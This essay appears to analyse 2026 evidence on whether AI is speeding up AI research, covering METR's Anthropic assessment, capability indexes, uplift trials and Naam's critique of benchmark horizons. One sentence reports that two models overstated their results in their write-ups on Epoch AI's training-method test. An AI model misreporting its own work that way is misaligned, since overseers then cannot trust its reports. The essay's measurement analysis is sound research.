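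In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day in November, but that figure is for the heaviest users, so the difference doesn't show that spending tripled.

### An index that sped up and one that did not

Success rates on delegated tasks don't directly show whether AI models are getting better faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the result at about 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

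Mowshowitz says that the baseline period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as the twelve months before October 2025. The difference hardly matters if progress was steady throughout the longer period. Both baselines begin around or after the 2024 speed-up in Epoch AI's index, so METR's finding is about an acceleration beyond that one.

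The interval around the estimate of 1.9 is wide enough to include both 1.3, which would be hard to notice, and 3, which would be extraordinary. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic said that it might soon meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The estimate is too uncertain to determine whether the threshold has been met, and little about AI would change if the true figure moved from 1.9 to 2.1.

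The case for a change of pace also depends on which models the graph includes. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in slope. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible, and the latest one raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Progress may have both jumped and sped up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the graph using different groups of models, such as public models only or the largest model family at each date. A substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. METR's trend line rises by 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. If the index gained 29 points in the year to October 2026, and the underlying trend was 15 points a year for the first six months and 24.5 for the rest, the trend would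 account for about 20 points and the jump for about 9. The forecast for the following year would then be a gain of 24.5 points instead of 29.

METR had access to much more than this index, including data on training methods and computing power, benchmark results for internal models, and interviews with staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily end the argument.

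Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to its increased computing power and investment, which is a good reason not to credit AI. In late November, *The News International* reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report unless something changed quickly or the two statements used different standards.

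### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but summaries of this finding differ slightly. Mowshowitz writes that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra writes that a mixture of causes may have started it, but that AI is probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace continues. METR's detailed reasons are redacted.

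Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from a larger research effort. An index would still show faster growth, but whether that growth lasts would depend on how long the easier gains continue.

Cotra also explains why doubling the pace of progress would require AI to help researchers far more than twofold. Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power for training and because better methods make that power go further. If $g_c$ is the growth rate from computing power and $g_s$ the rate from better methods, the original pace is $g_c + g_s$. To double it without faster growth in computing power, the rate from better methods has to rise to $g_c + 2g_s$, which is

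$$\frac{g_c + 2g_s}{g_s} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

times its old value. If computing power originally contributed half as much as better methods, this is 2.5. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 but uses 2 to 3 to allow for some of the speed-up having other causes.

Finding better methods also takes both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$. Suppose they matter equally:

$$g_s \propto L^{1/2} E^{1/2}$$

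With $E$ fixed, improving methods two to three times as fast takes the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

The estimate is sensitive to the assumed balance between labour and experiments. A 2.5-fold gain in the rate at which methods improve implies about 6 times as much labour if the two are equally important, about 4 times if labour's exponent is two thirds, and nearly 16 times if it is one third. The claims that AI has doubled progress and that it has made researchers ten times as productive may therefore describe the same acceleration, though the second depends on several more assumptions.

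### Keeping the research task fixed

Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of OpenAI's changing task mix. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

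Random assignment makes this good evidence that Fable 5 helped more on this task than a model released four months earlier. The 1.8 and Anthropic's 1.9 measure different things. METR compared people using one model with people using the other, not people with and without AI. It had no earlier pair of models to compare, so the result doesn't show whether such gains were getting larger. The task also has a result that a computer can check.

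Epoch AI's October test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), required more originality. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and they ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't explain this result, because the metric gives partial credit. The result suggests that models were still poor at this kind of invention, though one method is a very small sample. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their improvement doesn't show a jump in the ability to invent one.

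Fable 5 is a useful example because many people measured it. It was two weeks ahead of trend on Epoch AI's index and made people much faster at optimising a script, but it made almost no progress on inventing a training method. These results are compatible, but each would support a different conclusion about AI research.

In another test, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. That standard is fairly demanding, so a model could have come much closer to it than its predecessors and still failed. The result is evidence of how good models were in November 2026, but it doesn't show how fast they were improving.

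### Ramez Naam's case against benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy tasks over the messier ones people do at work. Data from OpenAI and Google now show how agents perform on messier tasks, and Naam thinks forecasters should use them instead of benchmarks.

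Naam compares horizons at 80 percent success. One comparison uses *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The others estimate METR's horizon from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure the longest horizons.

| Benchmark or forecast | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from index scores, same models | 33 | 41 |
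| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimate for the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

The direction of the gap is convincing. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. METR has also found that agents succeed much less often when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. But the ratios depend heavily on how Naam makes the comparison. Matching the models reduces the gap with OpenAI from 133-fold to 33-fold, so the first row of the table is the fairest comparison.

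The success level makes an even bigger difference to the growth rate. The OpenAI success rates that EconoTimes reports allow a rough check. Placing each rate at the geometric middle of its band (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's type of curve through the two points gives:

| Success level | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
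| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50 percent horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, but the 80 percent horizon barely grew, which is close to what Naam found. This happened because the odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80 percent at a shorter task length. The 80 percent estimates are also far shorter than the shortest task in either band. If agents had completed 32 percent of the longer tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the October estimate would be 28 minutes instead of 16. Slow growth in the 80 percent horizon is therefore weak evidence of slow progress unless data on shorter tasks confirm it.

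A ratio of horizons also exaggerates the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, and Naam's internal horizons fall within that range. If company tasks have a similar flat stretch, which nobody has shown, a model with a 12-minute horizon is nearly as able as one with a 30-minute horizon. That would leave a gap of about 13-fold between 30 minutes and Naam's matched estimate of six or seven hours.

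METR and OpenAI may also assign different lengths to the same task, because METR times people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's researchers already know the code. A task that takes a newcomer a day might take one of those researchers two hours, so agents could look less capable inside OpenAI even if they did the same work.

Naam responds to three objections, the first being that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. The comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't use the index and gives an even larger gap, although a poor forecast isn't evidence that METR's measurements are wrong.

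The second explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam's post uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and the post calls on Anthropic to do so. But at METR's rate of 3.6 months per doubling, a 33-fold difference equals about 18 months of progress. Public benchmark scores don't suggest a lead nearly that large, so Anthropic's position could explain only a small part of the gap.

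The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, seems the most serious. Researchers may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If a share $q$ of tasks is impossible, an agent needs a success rate of $0.8/(1-q)$ on the others to reach 80 percent overall. The next table shows how much this shortens the measured horizon if the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length.

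| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 times shorter | 1.3 times shorter |
| 15% | 4 times shorter | 1.4 times shorter |
| 19% | 20 times shorter | 1.6 times shorter |
| 20% | Zero | 1.7 times shorter |

If about a fifth of the tasks were impossible, this alone could produce Naam's 33-fold gap at 80 percent success. It would have much less effect at 50 percent, where the gap is still about 18-fold, with a horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks and the roughly two hours that OpenAI's figures imply. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of Naam's ratio but not for the basic finding that agents do worse on real research work. A constant share of impossible tasks also wouldn't slow the horizon's growth.

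Companies could test the objection by having experienced researchers attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed. Tasks that the researchers also failed should not count against AI.

### Matching tasks, metrics and periods

The 2026 results give very different answers to the question of whether AI research ability jumped:

| Source and tasks | Metric | Comparison | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
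| Kinniment and colleagues: verifiable tasks | 50% horizon | Successive frontier models | Doubles every 3.6 months | Fast, no clear jump |
| Kinniment and colleagues: designing evaluations | Staff ratings | A year earlier | "Clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar | Better, timing unknown |
| OpenAI: delegated tasks of 2 to 4 hours | Completed without help | March to October | 23% to 46% | Large gain, changing mix |
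| METR: Anthropic's benchmark index | Points per year | Before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | Probable change of pace |
| Google DeepMind: its own index | Rate of increase | Its earlier trend | Steady | No change of pace |
| METR: optimising one script | Time to equal result | Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 | 1.8 times as fast | Large gain, no trend |
| Epoch AI: inventing a training method | Share of human gain | None over time | 15% and 2% | Low level, pace unknown |
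| Hong: real work at Epoch AI | Employee standard | None over time | None of six passed | Below standard, pace unknown |

Several of the findings seem to conflict only because they cover different tasks. Agents can be good at monitoring training runs and bad at writing serving code, and a model can complete week-long verifiable tasks while its ideas for new evaluations are barely acceptable. Epoch AI's two tests also don't contradict reports of rapid improvement, because a model can improve quickly and still be below a researcher's standard.

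METR's steady doubling and Anthropic's faster pace are also compatible, because the horizon trend follows leading models across the industry, while the Anthropic estimate includes unreleased models from one company. Anthropic could have sped up while catching up with its competitors, without changing the industry's trend much. But this could explain the difference only for a short time. If Anthropic keeps gaining 29 points a year from a position near the frontier and releases its models promptly, the best public score should be about 15 points above Epoch AI's old trend line after a year, assuming the two indexes use similar scales.

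The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to dismiss because both used internal capability indexes in the same year. Their benchmarks or baseline periods may differ, or AI may have helped one company more than the other. An outside evaluator could check which explanation is right by scoring both companies' internal models on the same benchmarks and dating each model by when its developers first had it, rather than its public release date.

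The gap between benchmark tasks and company work also remains, although it is probably much smaller than Naam's largest ratios suggest. Matching the tasks can't show how much AI caused Anthropic's acceleration, because the same rise in an index could come from AI labour, more computing power or a new training method. To show this, Anthropic would have to publish how each of these changed, or let a second evaluator with the same access as METR check its conclusion.
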